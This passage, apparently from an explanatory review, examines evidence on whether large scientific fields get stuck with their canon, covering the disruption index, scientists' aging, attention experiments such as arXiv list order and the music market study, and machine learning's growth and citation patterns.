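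Zeng and colleagues also sorted the papers into specialties by the subject codes physicists choose for their own papers. In larger specialties, the correlation between disruption and citations was more negative, and the more disruptive half of papers received fewer citations than average. This evidence bears more directly on the claim about field size than most does, and the specialties are much narrower than the subjects Chu and Evans used. Zeng and colleagues conclude that overloaded readers in large specialties give less attention to disruptive work.

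However, the index could produce this pattern even if attention had nothing to do with originality. The sign of D depends on whether most of the papers that cite a work ignore its references. If every citing paper had the same probability of ignoring them, whatever the quality of the work, chance would still have a large influence on that majority for a work with five citations, but much less for a work with 50.

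| Probability that a citing paper ignores the references | Chance of a positive D with 5 citations | Chance of a positive D with 50 citations |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 90% |
| 40% | 32% | 6% |

Papers with a positive D are disproportionately the highly cited ones in the first row, as in physics before 1960, and the rarely cited ones in the second, as in physics after 2000. The rows differ only in how often authors cite a work together with its sources, and longer reference lists would cause that difference. If lists are longer in large specialties, that would also explain the difference between large and small specialties.

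Zeng and colleagues found that the trend over time remained when they considered only papers with at least ten citations, and when they controlled for the number of references. Neither check completely removes the effect of longer reference lists, because longer lists in the citing papers would also make those papers more likely to cite a work's sources.

The better evidence comes from measures that use only a paper's own references. Over the decades, papers that cited older, less popular or more unusually combined works also lost citations relative to other papers. Citing an obscure old paper is only weak evidence of originality, but these measures are not calculated the way D is. Applying them to specialties of different sizes in the same year would test neglect more convincingly.

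### Slow recognition of novel papers

Five years may also be too short a period in which to judge original work. Lin, Evans and Wu (2021), in *New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord*, studied novelty, which they define as an unusual combination of sources. For each pair of journals in a reference list, they calculated

z = (observed − expected) / standard deviation

where "observed" is how often papers cite the two journals together, and "expected" is how often they would do so if citations were shuffled at random. If papers cite a pair together 5 times, against an expected 20 with a standard deviation of 5, then z is −3 and the pair is unusual. A paper counts as highly atypical if its median pair has a negative z. Mark Granovetter's 1973 paper on social networks, which cited journals of both mathematical biology and sociology, was a more unusual combination then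 than it would be now.

Atypical papers were nearly twice as likely as conventional ones to be disruptive. They received fewer citations at first, and their disruption scores (D) took ten years or more to settle. Lin and colleagues expected such a delay because early readers tend to cite a new paper together with its sources, while later ones tend to cite it alone. But the correlation between a paper's typicality and its D was only −0.05, so the novelty of a single paper is little help in predicting whether it will be disruptive.

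In 2017, Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan reported a similar delay. Papers that cited new combinations of journals did less well than others in the first few years but were more likely to become very highly cited in the long run. Much of their recognition came from other fields. Chu and Evans counted only citations from within the same subject, so they would miss some of these papers' success.

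Novel papers may be recognized slowly in fields of any size, because few readers know both of the literatures they combine. Slow recognition alone therefore doesn't imply that large fields are to blame. Chu and Evans's argument holds only if the delay is longer, or permanent neglect is more common, where more papers appear each year. If recognition has become slower, D measured five years after publication will fall even if newer papers prove as disruptive as older ones after twenty.

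### Aging scientists

Even if disruption has declined, field size is not the only possible explanation. Another is the age of researchers. In May 2026, Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, Lingfei Wu and colleagues published *Aging and the narrowing of scientific innovation* in *Science*. Chu's co-author James Evans also worked on the study. It covered 12.5 million people who had published at least three papers between 1960 and 2020, according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*.

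The researchers measured age from a scientist's first publication. The chance of writing a paper among the 10% most disruptive fell steadily over a career. Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news service, reports that novelty, in the sense of new combinations, rose. Older scientists cited older work. According to ERR Novaator's *Analüüs*, the papers scientists cited most often over their careers had appeared about two years before they first published. Hindustan Times' *Why science is becoming less innovative* adds that older researchers were more likely to criticize newer papers and less likely to have their own work criticized.

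In more than 190,000 research teams, the corresponding author (the member who handles correspondence about a paper and often leads the work) changed between papers. ERR Novaator reports that these teams cited noticeably newer work when the corresponding author was younger. This is stronger evidence that a leader's age matters than a comparison of unrelated young and old scientists, although a team may change its leader because it is changing its topic.

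The average age of the papers a scientist cites rises by about one month for each year of their career, compared with twelve months if they kept citing exactly the same papers. If the average career age in a field rose by ten years, the direct effect would be to make references less than a year older. Older scientists could also influence what others cite, since they often review papers and lead teams.

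*The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008) found that professors over about 40 tend to keep to a basic set of references and follow new publications less actively. But fields may cite older work for reasons unrelated to their members' ages, such as growth in the literature.

Cui and colleagues tested whether researchers' age causes the change by comparing the United States, which ended mandatory retirement for academics in 1994, with Britain, which kept it until 2011. They report that American papers began to cite older work than British ones did after 1994. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* disputes this because the difference was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999, when it was about 0.3 years, and because references had been getting older in both countries long before 1994. In Web of Science data for 1995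 to 2024, the average age of references was 10 years for American papers and 9.9 for British ones. These figures suggest that retirement rules had little lasting effect.

The comparison between countries is weaker still. Cui and colleagues found more disruptive papers in countries with younger researchers, such as China and India. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* uses their data to show that Iraq and Nigeria have the highest shares of papers with positive scores, at 57.5% and 56%. China's share is 26.9%, although its researchers have almost the same average career age. The earlier calculation suggests that when most citing papers also cite a work's references, papers with few citations are much more likely to have a positive D by chance. Papers from small and poorly funded research systems may therefore score highly only because fewer people cite them.

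### Harder ideas

Another rival explanation is that the remaining discoveries are harder to make. Bloom and colleagues, whose estimates Chu and Evans use as evidence of slower progress, define research productivity so that

growth in output = research productivity × number of researchers

The best-known example in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) is the number of transistors on a computer chip. The number kept doubling about every two years, but by the time of the study this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Each researcher's productivity had therefore fallen to less than an eighteenth of its earlier level.

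This fits Chu and Evans's argument if additional researchers get in each other's way, but it fits equally well if engineers made the easy improvements first, or if each generation has to learn more before it can contribute. The calculation measures the fall in productivity but does not identify its cause. It also does not directly involve citations, and chip makers can adopt a better manufacturing process without waiting for it to enter a canon.

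Park and colleagues doubt that easy discoveries have run out, because D fell in much the same way across fields, and fields seem unlikely to all exhaust them at once. This is reasonable if the decline is real, but missing references and longer reference lists would also affect many fields at about the same time, so the similarity is equally good evidence that the decline is an artifact.

### Telling the causes apart

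Field size, aging, the difficulty of ideas and the length of reference lists all tend to increase over time, so a chart of falling disruption cannot separate their effects. These explanations have different implications for fields that shrink or stop growing.

| Explanation | Where disruption should be lowest in a given year | If a field's yearly output fell sharply |
|---|---|---|
| Field size | Fields that publish the most papers | Disruption recovers |
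| Aging | Fields whose authors have the longest careers | No recovery, and a further fall if fewer young people enter |
| Harder ideas | Fields that have already used up the most easy discoveries | No recovery |
| Longer reference lists | Fields with the longest lists | No change in D unless lists shorten |

A field that expands quickly takes in many newcomers, so its average career age usually falls. Such a field should become more disruptive for a while if aging researchers are the main cause of the decline in disruption, but less disruptive if field size is the main cause. Park and colleagues cite studies that found rising disruption in some young or rapidly changing fields, including artificial intelligence and fetal surgery. Rising disruption in artificial intelligence is hard to reconcile with a simple effect of size, though it fits an influx of young researchers or a supply of new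 ideas that are still easy to find.

Fields that shrink could help show whether progress slows because fields are large or because new ideas are harder to find. Suppose funding cuts reduced a field's output from 20,000 papers a year to 10,000, while its authors' average career age and the length of its reference lists stayed the same. If crowding had been the problem, new papers should soon gain attention and displace older ones more easily. Halving the output would not have this effect if the problem was that the easy discoveries had already been made.

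## Experiments and natural experiments on scientific attention

Researchers cannot easily double a field's output to see how its canon changes, so they have tested separate steps of Chu and Evans's argument. They have done this by randomly changing what people see or by using accidents that have nearly the same effect. The argument depends on attention being scarce and on popularity attracting more popularity. It is stronger if reviewers resist unfamiliar ideas and if established scientists deter challengers. It also depends on these effects growing as a field publishes more papers, but the experiments provide much less evidence about that.

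### Popularity in a music market

Separating the effects of quality and early luck on a ranking would require running history several times from the same starting point. Salganik, Dodds and Watts did this with music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. On their website, 14,341 visitors, most of whom came from a site for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some visitors, chosen at random, saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how many times earlier visitors in their own "world" had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads in each of the eight worlds, so it had eight separate chances to become a hit.

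The visitors who saw no download counts could not follow anyone else's choices, so their downloads provided a measure of quality. Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in this group, as measured by the Gini coefficient. A song's share of downloads also differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of this group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

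A ranking can be both stable and arbitrary. Suppose two equally good songs start with one download each, and every new visitor downloads one of them with a probability equal to its current share of downloads. After a thousand visitors the shares hardly move, because each new download is a small part of the total. But they can settle anywhere between 0 and 100%, and in half of all runs one of the songs ends up with more than 75%.

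The first version of the experiment arranged the songs randomly in a grid. In a second version, visitors who saw the counts also saw the songs in a single column, with the most popular at the top. Inequality and unpredictability both increased. This layout is closer to that of a search engine that sorts papers by citations, but it gave popular songs a prominent place as well as a high count, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

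*Leading the Herd astray* describes a later experiment with 12,207 participants, in which the researchers reversed the songs' popularity ranking. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

These experiments are strong evidence that visible popularity leads to more popularity, at least for songs. Science may be less arbitrary, because a researcher who tries a popular method can discover that it doesn't work. A more important limitation is that all 48 songs started at the same time, so the experiments don't show how hard it is for a new song to overtake an established hit, which is the situation new papers face.

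### The order of a reading list

Physicists post many of their papers on arXiv, an online archive, before journals publish them. Every weekday arXiv announces the new papers in each subject, roughly in the order they arrived. The announcement includes full abstracts, so only the first two papers fit on a normal screen. The next day arXiv posts a new list, and it keeps no visible record of the old order.

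Haque and Ginsparg (2009) studied 23,165 astrophysics papers from 2002 to 2004. Several years after being announced, papers that had been at the top of a day's list had a median citation count 83% higher than those lower down.

Much of this difference came from authors choosing when to submit. The deadline for each day's list was 4 p.m. Eastern time, and some authors submitted just after it to get the top place on the next list. They seem to have done this with their better papers. Papers that arrived within ten minutes of the deadline had a median of 20 citations, compared with 9 for those that arrived more than half an hour after it.

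To isolate the effect of position, Haque and Ginsparg looked at papers that had reached the top of the day's list by accident, for example because nobody had submitted early that day. The median citation count of these papers was still 44% higher than that of papers lower down. The advantage was 38% in one branch of particle physics and 71% in another. Which papers reached the top this way was not completely random, because days without early submissions may have been quiet days with short lists, which would have given these papers less competition.

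The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) circulates new work in economics through a weekly email, which had more than 23,000 subscribers. The order of papers in this email was closer to random, because it followed the order in which staff finished checking them, which authors could not predict. In *It's Good to Be First*, Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues examined 2,110 papers from 2013 and 2014 and found that the first paper on a list got 33% more views and 29% more downloads. Among 2,018 papers from 2012 and 2013, those listed first received 27% more citations.

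These figures are coefficients from a logarithmic model. Converted to ordinary percentages, they are about 39%, 34% and 31%. The effect on citations is uncertain, with a 95% range from about 1% to 69%.

The last paper on the NBER list also got more views and downloads than those in the middle, though not clearly more citations. Haque and Ginsparg (2010), in *Last but not Least*, found that papers near the end of the particle physics lists gained both readers and citations. Feenberg and colleagues suggest that readers skim the lists, where the two ends stand out. Skimming fits the pattern better than gradual fatigue, which would leave the last paper with the least attention.

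Surprisingly, a paper's position on one day can still affect its citations years later. Haque and Ginsparg suggest that extra readers lead to a few early citations, which then attract more. They also describe a natural experiment with newspaper coverage. Research that a newspaper covered usually received extra citations, but during a distribution strike, when its journalists kept preparing stories that never reached readers, the research in those stories did not. This suggests that publicity caused the extra citations, rather than the journalists' ability to pick important research.

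However, more readers do not always mean more citations. In a trial that Haque and Ginsparg cite, Davis and colleagues made randomly chosen articles in 11 journals free to read. A year later, these articles had been downloaded more than the others but not cited more. A year is a short time to collect citations, so an effect could still appear later.

The studies of list order are good evidence that attention is scarce. If subscribers weighed every title equally, the order would not matter. But scarce attention doesn't necessarily favor canonical papers. A paper's place on these lists has little to do with the fame of earlier work, so which new papers benefit is largely a matter of chance, and an unknown one may even be helped. In the three physics subjects, accidental first place also added only three to five citations at the median, far too few to bring a paper into the canon of a large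 field.

### Citation counts and famous authors

The overload argument also depends on readers using reputation as a guide. In *How status of research papers affects the way they are read*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2022) asked nearly 10,000 authors about papers they had recently cited, including how good the papers were and how much they had influenced the authors' work. The survey sometimes showed a paper's citation count and sometimes hid it. Seeing a low count made respondents think less of a paper's quality.

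The respondents had already cited these papers, so the count affected their opinion of work they presumably knew. It might matter more for an unfamiliar paper, when researchers have little other information to judge it by. But the survey experiment measured only opinions, not whether seeing a count changes what researchers later read or cite.

Readers often see citation counts when they look for papers. According to a Social Science Space post about the study (2022), readers had found most of the papers through common database searches, which usually show citation counts beside the results. About nine papers lose from these signals for every one that gains, according to the same post. New papers probably lose, since every paper starts with no citations.

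The survey's respondents had also discovered highly cited papers earlier in their projects, heard of them more often through social contacts and read them more closely. This is some evidence that authors don't cite famous papers merely as "intellectual badges". Teplitskiy and colleagues conclude that these papers are even more influential than their citation counts suggest. If they are right, a growing concentration of citations would probably reflect a real concentration of attention.

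This comparison is weaker than the experiment with hidden counts, because highly cited papers may be better and deserve a closer reading. One of the co-authors also writes in a post for LSE (2022) that most citations did not reflect much influence, contrary to the usual belief.

An author's fame can also attract citations. Pierre Azoulay, Toby Stuart and Yanbo Wang studied scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American funder of biomedical research, had appointed as investigators, a prestigious honor. As MIT News explains, they looked at papers published before the appointment, so the honor could not have affected the papers' quality. According to The Hospitalist's *Researcher status affects paper popularity, study suggests*, citations rose 12% above the expected level after the appointment. The effect was much larger for papers published shortly before it.

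This is fairly direct evidence for Merton's Matthew effect. The honor did less for older papers, perhaps because they already had reputations of their own. But a 12% increase is modest, and the extra citations go to whatever the honored scientist has written, including recent papers that are far from canonical.

### Reviewers and unfamiliar ideas

New ideas usually need funding before they can become papers, and reviewers help decide which proposals get it. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports on a grant competition at a research university in which reviewers were randomly assigned to proposals, producing 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise.

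Funders normally choose reviewers who know the topic, so a low score could reflect either the proposal or the choice of reviewer. Randomly assigning reviewers with different expertise to the same proposal separates these two effects, so the experiment is good evidence that experts score work close to their own more harshly.

It is weaker evidence of a bias against novelty, because the applicants decided how novel to make their proposals. The novel proposals may also have been riskier or less well worked out, so reviewers could have been right to mark them down. Random assignment rules out only the possibility that novel proposals scored low because they went to unusually harsh reviewers.

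The low scores for novel proposals are consistent with Chu and Evans's claim about overloaded reviewers. But reviewers also gave lower scores to proposals on the topics they knew best, so familiarity alone did not raise scores. The experiment did not test overload, because it varied who read each proposal, not how much each reviewer had to read. A direct test would give some reviewers more proposals than others and compare how they scored the same novel one.

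### When a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested this idea by studying 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Their average age at death was 61.

Azoulay and colleagues used PubMed to build a subfield around each of a scientist's recent papers, much as Kang and colleagues later did. They compared 3,076 subfields that had lost a leading scientist with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientist was still alive. Both groups had published at similar rates before the deaths.

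After a scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison group. People who had never worked with the scientist published 8.6% more, and after five years their extra papers had made up for the collaborators' decline. The increase was largest among papers that later became highly cited. The table gives percentages calculated from the published coefficients.

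| Papers by non-collaborators, by later citations | Change after the death |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter of all papers that year | −3% (not clearly different from zero) |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The new authors came mostly from other fields, and rivals inside the subfield did not take over. The newcomers worked on the subfield's central topics but drew on different literature. Papers that cited none of the subfield's earlier work increased by about 14%, while those that cited some of it did not increase.

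Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a leader. The leaders don't seem to have kept outsiders away by controlling money or journals. Fewer than 1% of them sat on the panels that review grants for the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of this research. But a leader's surviving collaborators could still limit entry, and fewer outsiders arrived where those collaborators had influence over funding or publication.

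The evidence that a leader's presence affects what others publish is strong, because the timing of a death has little to do with the state of the subfield. About 41% of the deaths were sudden, and the main results held for these too. But the effect on any one subfield is small. If outsiders were publishing three papers a year, an 8.6% increase would mean about one extra paper every four years.

The implications for the canon are less clear, because a scientist's famous papers remain after the scientist dies. Those papers may have lost citation share, since the number of outsiders' papers that did not cite the dead scientist grew by 16%, about twice as much as the number that did. But the study measures who enters a subfield and what they write, not whether its most-cited papers change.

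The subfields were also small, with an average of about 76 papers when the scientist died, few enough for one researcher to read. The volume of biomedical research as a whole may have overloaded outsiders, but a leader's deterrent effect doesn't seem to require a large field and could keep a canon stable in a small specialty just as well.

### Whether more papers make these effects stronger

The experiments support the claims that attention is scarce and that visible popularity attracts more popularity, and they give weaker support to the claim that reviewers rate novel work lower. None of them varies the number of papers in a field, so they do not show whether these effects are stronger in large fields, as they would have to be to explain why large fields have more stable canons.

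The closest substitute for field size is the length of a list of papers. Feenberg and colleagues compared NBER emails that listed between 7 and 45 papers. The readers and the type of paper stayed much the same across emails, which is an advantage over comparing different fields.

| Advantage of first place | Lists of more than 20 papers | Shorter lists |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 48% | 34% |
| Downloads | 44% | 40% |
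| Citations | 49% | 28% |

All three differences are in the direction the overload argument predicts, but each is smaller than its standard error, so chance could easily have produced them.

Feenberg and colleagues also cite a 2013 study by Novarese and Wilson of emails from RePEc, another service that announces economics papers. Papers listed first got more downloads there too, especially in longer lists. But the editors normally put the papers they considered most valuable at the top, and the average paper had only five downloads.

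The three physics subjects that Haque and Ginsparg studied also had lists of different lengths.

| Subject | Average papers per list | Extra downloads for accidental first place | Extra citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle physics, theory | 12.8 | 44% | 38% |
| Particle physics, phenomenology | 15.9 | 46% | 71% |
| Astrophysics | 29.8 | 53% | 44% |

The advantage in downloads rises slightly with the length of the list, but the advantage in citations does not. With only three subjects, neither pattern means much. The citation figures are also rough because they compare medians that are small whole numbers. In phenomenology, the leaders' median of 12 citations against 7 gives an advantage of 71%, but a median of 11 would have given 57%.

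Even if readers skim long and short lists in the same way, they leave more papers unread on a longer list. A reader who looks closely at only two papers covers 29% of the shortest NBER list and 4% of the longest. But a larger field also has more readers, and they may not all choose the same two papers. Growth protects the canon only if new papers lose attention and that attention goes to famous papers. List experiments can't test this because the famous papers are not on the lists.

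In January 2009, arXiv divided astrophysics into six smaller sections, creating a useful natural experiment. Readers could still ask for the combined list, but many preferred a shorter one. Comparing papers listed first by accident before and after the change would show whether shorter lists reduce the advantage of being first when the field stays the same size.

The music market could provide a better test. Salganik and colleagues suspect that social influence would have been stronger with more than 48 songs, but they did not vary the number. Researchers could offer 48 songs in some worlds and 480 in others, with ten times as many visitors in the larger worlds to keep average downloads per song equal. They could then add new songs every week and count how many reached the top. If good new songs succeeded less often in the larger worlds, that would be direct evidence that crowding helps established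 hits stay on top.

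## Machine learning as a test case

Machine learning, in which computers learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, is among the largest and fastest-growing fields of research. Yet researchers have replaced its leading methods more than once since 2012, which should be very hard if large fields get stuck with their canon.

The first replacement was deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. It took off in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition network. The second was the transformer, a network design from 2017 that large language models use. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026), Lu, Bao and colleagues, including James Evans, count language models themselves as a third breakthrough.

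### How large the field has become

In September 2026, arXiv received a record 40,363 papers. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives 9,869 for September 2016 and 20,569 for September 2024, so monthly submissions doubled in about eight years and then nearly doubled again in two. These totals cover all subjects on arXiv, including physics and mathematics. According to the news site The Insider, the artificial intelligence section (cs.AI) grew more than sixfold in those two years while the other sections doubled. The others must have grown somewhat less than that, because arXiv as a whole did not quite double.

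Gault (2026), writing for 404 Media, attributes the sixfold rise to all of computer science, which is very unlikely to be correct. ArXiv's monthly total rose by 19,794 papers. If no other section shrank, a category that grew sixfold had at most 3,959 papers in September 2024. Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, counted about 3,700 papers a month in 2022 in just eight sections of computer science. The smaller category, cs.AI, is a poor guide to the whole field. From 2013 to 2022 it had fewer papers than the sections for computer vision, machine learning or language processing.

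Machine learning researchers publish mainly at yearly conferences. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) collects the 2024 and 2025 submission counts for two leading ones, NeurIPS and ICLR. The 2026 counts come from *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) for NeurIPS and *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) for ICLR. The other figures in the table come from *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) for AAAI, *Rejoinder* (2026) for ICML, and the Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026) for CVPR. CVPR's 2025 figure is calculated from the reported 24% rise.

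| Conference | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 15,671 | 21,575 | 30,709 |
| AAAI | not given | about 15,000 | over 30,000 |
| ICML | not given | not given | 26,600 |
| ICLR | 7,262 | 11,603 | 19,525 |
| CVPR | not given | about 13,000 | 16,092 |

ICLR had about 490 submissions in 2017, according to *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026). Arbuzov and colleagues, citing *Nature*, write that the conference's 2027 submissions look set to exceed 60,000.

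Adding up the table would overstate the number of new papers, because authors often send a rejected paper to the next conference. Published papers are a safer measure of field size. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports that five leading AI conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024.

A broader count gives a much larger field. Lu and colleagues found 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025 in OpenAlex, and AI's share of the yearly total had passed 55% by 2025. Even if computer science output in 2025 was only average for the period, the field would have produced about 110,000 AI papers that year. Chu and Evans's main trend line gives a correlation of about 0.74 between successive top-50 lists in a field of that size.

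Machine learning is also growing faster than any field that Houssard and colleagues studied. The 42% rise in NeurIPS submissions from 2025 to 2026 corresponds to an α of 0.35 in their urn model, while the highest value among their 16 disciplines was 0.14. So whether size or growth rate causes ossification, the canon of machine learning should be hard to change.

### Younger references

Natural language processing has the longest record of how old its cited works are. *Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) examined about 71,500 papers from the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive. About 62% of the works these papers cited were from the previous five years. The share of citations to work at least ten years old rose to about 30% in 2014, then fell to about 17.5% in 2021. Singh and colleagues attribute the decline to deep learning and, later, the transformer.

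Nguyen and Eger then compared language processing with other fields, using about 300,000 arXiv papers from 2013 to 2022. The table shows the average age, in years, of the works these papers cited.

| arXiv section | 2013 | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language processing | 10.9 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| Computer vision | 9.5 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Machine learning | 10.9 | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| Artificial intelligence | 17.6 | 8.3 | 7.2 |
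| Cryptography and security | 9.7 | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| Data structures and algorithms | 13.0 | 14.4 | 14.2 |
| Particle physics, phenomenology | 10.3 | 13.1 | 13.7 |

All four AI sections moved towards newer work, while the average for the rest of computer science hardly changed. The shift had nearly stopped by 2020 except in cs.AI. The data end just as ChatGPT appeared, so they cover the deep learning and early transformer years.

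Nguyen and Eger blame the pace of the field and not any bias among language researchers. Knowledge that dates quickly would have this effect, but so would growth in the number of papers, even if nothing became outdated any faster. Suppose a paper's chance of being cited falls at a constant rate d as it ages, and the number of papers grows at a rate g. Once growth has been steady for long enough,

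average age of a citation = 1 / (d + g)

With d and g both at 0.05, the average is 10 years. If g rises to 0.12, the average falls to 5.9 years because there are far more recent papers to cite. This drop is nearly as large as the whole change in language processing, and many AI conferences have grown faster than a g of 0.12.

A field can also have an old canon even when the papers it cites are recent on average. In Chu and Evans's figures for a field with 100,000 papers a year, the top 0.1% of papers received 5.7% of citations. If that group stopped changing for five years and everything else stayed the same, the average age of citations would rise by less than 0.3 years, because the average mostly depends on the other 94% of citations.

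Singh and colleagues found that highly cited papers went on collecting citations for longer than others did. They also report that citation ages in language processing have become less diverse since 2014, but they measure diversity as 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the papers' average citation ages. By that formula, a year in which every paper cited only work from the year before would get the highest possible score. The falling share of older citations is therefore better evidence of a shift to recent work.

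Two other findings bear more directly on renewal. Nguyen and Eger found that references the search engine Semantic Scholar had classed as highly influential, mainly because the citing paper mentioned them repeatedly, were 0.8 years younger than the average reference. Authors were evidently making real use of recent work, not just adding it to a list of classics. Lu and colleagues found that attention to the breakthroughs themselves rose to a sharp peak and then fell; attention to Bradford's protein test, by contrast, has lasted.

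### Narrower topics and methods

New machine learning papers might quickly replace older ones even as research covers fewer kinds of problem. Klinger and colleagues concluded in *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) that the diversity of topics had stagnated. They measured diversity in three ways. Balance is higher when papers are spread evenly among topics, while the Weitzman measure adds up the distances between topics and ignores how many papers each one has. Rao-Stirling diversity accounts for both evenness and distance. If one of ten topics came to hold 91% of papers and the others held 1% each, balance would fall sharply but the Weitzman measure would not change.

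Unlike the other measures in Klinger and colleagues' data, the Weitzman measure grew at first and then stagnated in most versions. The range of topics is a separate question from how papers are spread among them. Both results describe AI before large language models, when a few thousand papers could be a large part of the literature.

Research communities working on a given task have also come to rely on fewer datasets, as Koch and colleagues found in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021). In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) argue that benchmarks, which score every method on the same test, helped make the field uniform. Citations to particular methods may not show this uniformity, because many new methods can replace one another on a single dataset.

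Lu and colleagues provide the most recent evidence. They took the ten most distinctive words in each computer science abstract and calculated a Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly papers used them. The coefficient stayed flat from 1990 to 2017, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 over the next eight years. The Gini coefficient for citations rose from 0.60 to 0.69 and then fell slightly, although their citation data are sparse before 2012.

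The timing does not fit the argument about field size well. Computer science grew for 27 years without narrowing by this measure, then narrowed just after the transformer appeared. If gradual overload were the cause, the narrowing should have started earlier. Lu and colleagues conclude that size alone is not enough to narrow a field, and that breakthroughs narrow it by drawing researchers towards them.

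But their coefficients cover all of computer science, and AI's share of it grew from 40% to over 55% during the same eight years. If AI papers share much of their vocabulary, the coefficient would rise as AI expanded, even if AI stayed as varied as before. The finding is good evidence that computer science has shifted towards AI, but weaker evidence that AI has narrowed.

The same problem affects their figures for researchers who changed subfield. Of 918,862 such moves between AI, systems and theory, 54% ended in AI. The other 46% include everyone who left AI, so there could have been as many as 46 departures for every 54 arrivals. AI had a net gain of researchers every year, but the headline figure may exaggerate how one-sided the movement was.

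Lu and colleagues also count each noun in the abstracts as an idea if at least ten papers use it in two successive years. New ideas surged after AlexNet and again after the transformer, then became rarer. By this measure, AI still produced more new ideas than other parts of computer science and lost fewer, and its lead grew with each breakthrough.

Counting nouns misses some changes and may exaggerate others. "Transformer" and "attention" were old words when AI researchers gave them new meanings, so neither would count as a new idea if enough earlier papers had used it. Nouns that first appeared in 2025 could not qualify because the data included no later year that could confirm them. This could explain part of the apparent downturn after 2022, which Lu and colleagues consider too recent for a definite claim.

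### Overloaded reviewers

Conference records allow a rough test of whether growth overwhelms reviewers. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS had two committees independently judge a sample of its submissions. Arbuzov and colleagues report that the two lists of accepted papers overlapped by 50% in 2014 and 49% in 2021. Submissions grew more than fivefold between the two trials, according to *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies*. The overlap should have fallen if overload had made reviewers less consistent.

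One reason may be that a growing field also brings in more reviewers. From 2024 to 2025, ICLR's submissions rose by 60%, but its list of reviewers more than doubled, from 8,950 to 18,325. NeurIPS also had slightly fewer submissions per reviewer in 2025 than in 2024. For ICLR 2026, *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* counts 76,139 reviews by 18,054 people, or about four each.

New reviewers may know less about the papers they receive. In 73,089 reviews from 45 conferences and other venues, Lu and colleagues found that reviewers' confidence in their own judgment fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025. Confidence also fell outside AI, so the growth of AI may not be the only cause. NeurIPS has more than tripled in size since the second committee experiment, and agreement could have worsened.

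Reviewers agreed least about the papers they chose to highlight. In 2021, each NeurIPS committee picked between 25 and 29 papers from the shared sample for special presentation, and only three were on both lists. Picking at random from the 882 papers would have produced about one match. So luck strongly affects which new papers get the most attention from a conference. That makes recognition less reliable for a good new idea, but it doesn't particularly favor the canon.

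### Results that anyone can check

Deep learning might have spread because people could quickly see that it worked. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), a blog post about Chu and Evans's paper, suggests that new tools, such as deep learning and the gene-editing method CRISPR, can still take over a large field if individuals or small laboratories can check them easily. The post argues that new theories have a harder time because their success depends more on social dynamics. It offers no data for this.

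Nguyen and Eger's figures partly support the idea. By 2022, the average citation age was much higher in particle physics phenomenology and in the mathematics of differential equations (17.2 years) than in any AI section. But in 2013, language processing and particle physics had nearly the same average. Researchers could already run a language program and score its output in 2013, so ease of checking cannot by itself explain why the two averages later diverged. It may have allowed a better method to spread once one existed.

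The earlier history of neural networks suggests that quick checks, which help ideas that already work, can hurt ideas that need years of development first. Lu and colleagues note that neural networks spent decades as a minority approach that most of the field had largely discarded. A benchmark compares methods using the data and computers available today, so it can't show which method would win with a thousand times more of both.

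Easy checking can even keep an old method in use. Any biochemist can confirm in an afternoon that Bradford's test measures protein, which is presumably one reason it has stayed at the top for decades. To displace such a method, a rival must do clearly better at something users care about, as AlexNet and the transformer did. A slightly more accurate protein test might not be enough.

The explanation also depends on who can do the checking. A small laboratory can test a language model released by others, but it usually cannot afford to train one of the same size to see whether a different design would have done better. A challenge to the basic design of the largest models has become more like an untested theory than a tool anyone can try.

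A stronger test would compare fields that grew at similar rates but differ in how quickly researchers can check a result. Machine learning combines fast growth, easy checking and several breakthroughs, so its history alone cannot show which of these kept researchers citing recent work.

### Papers written with AI

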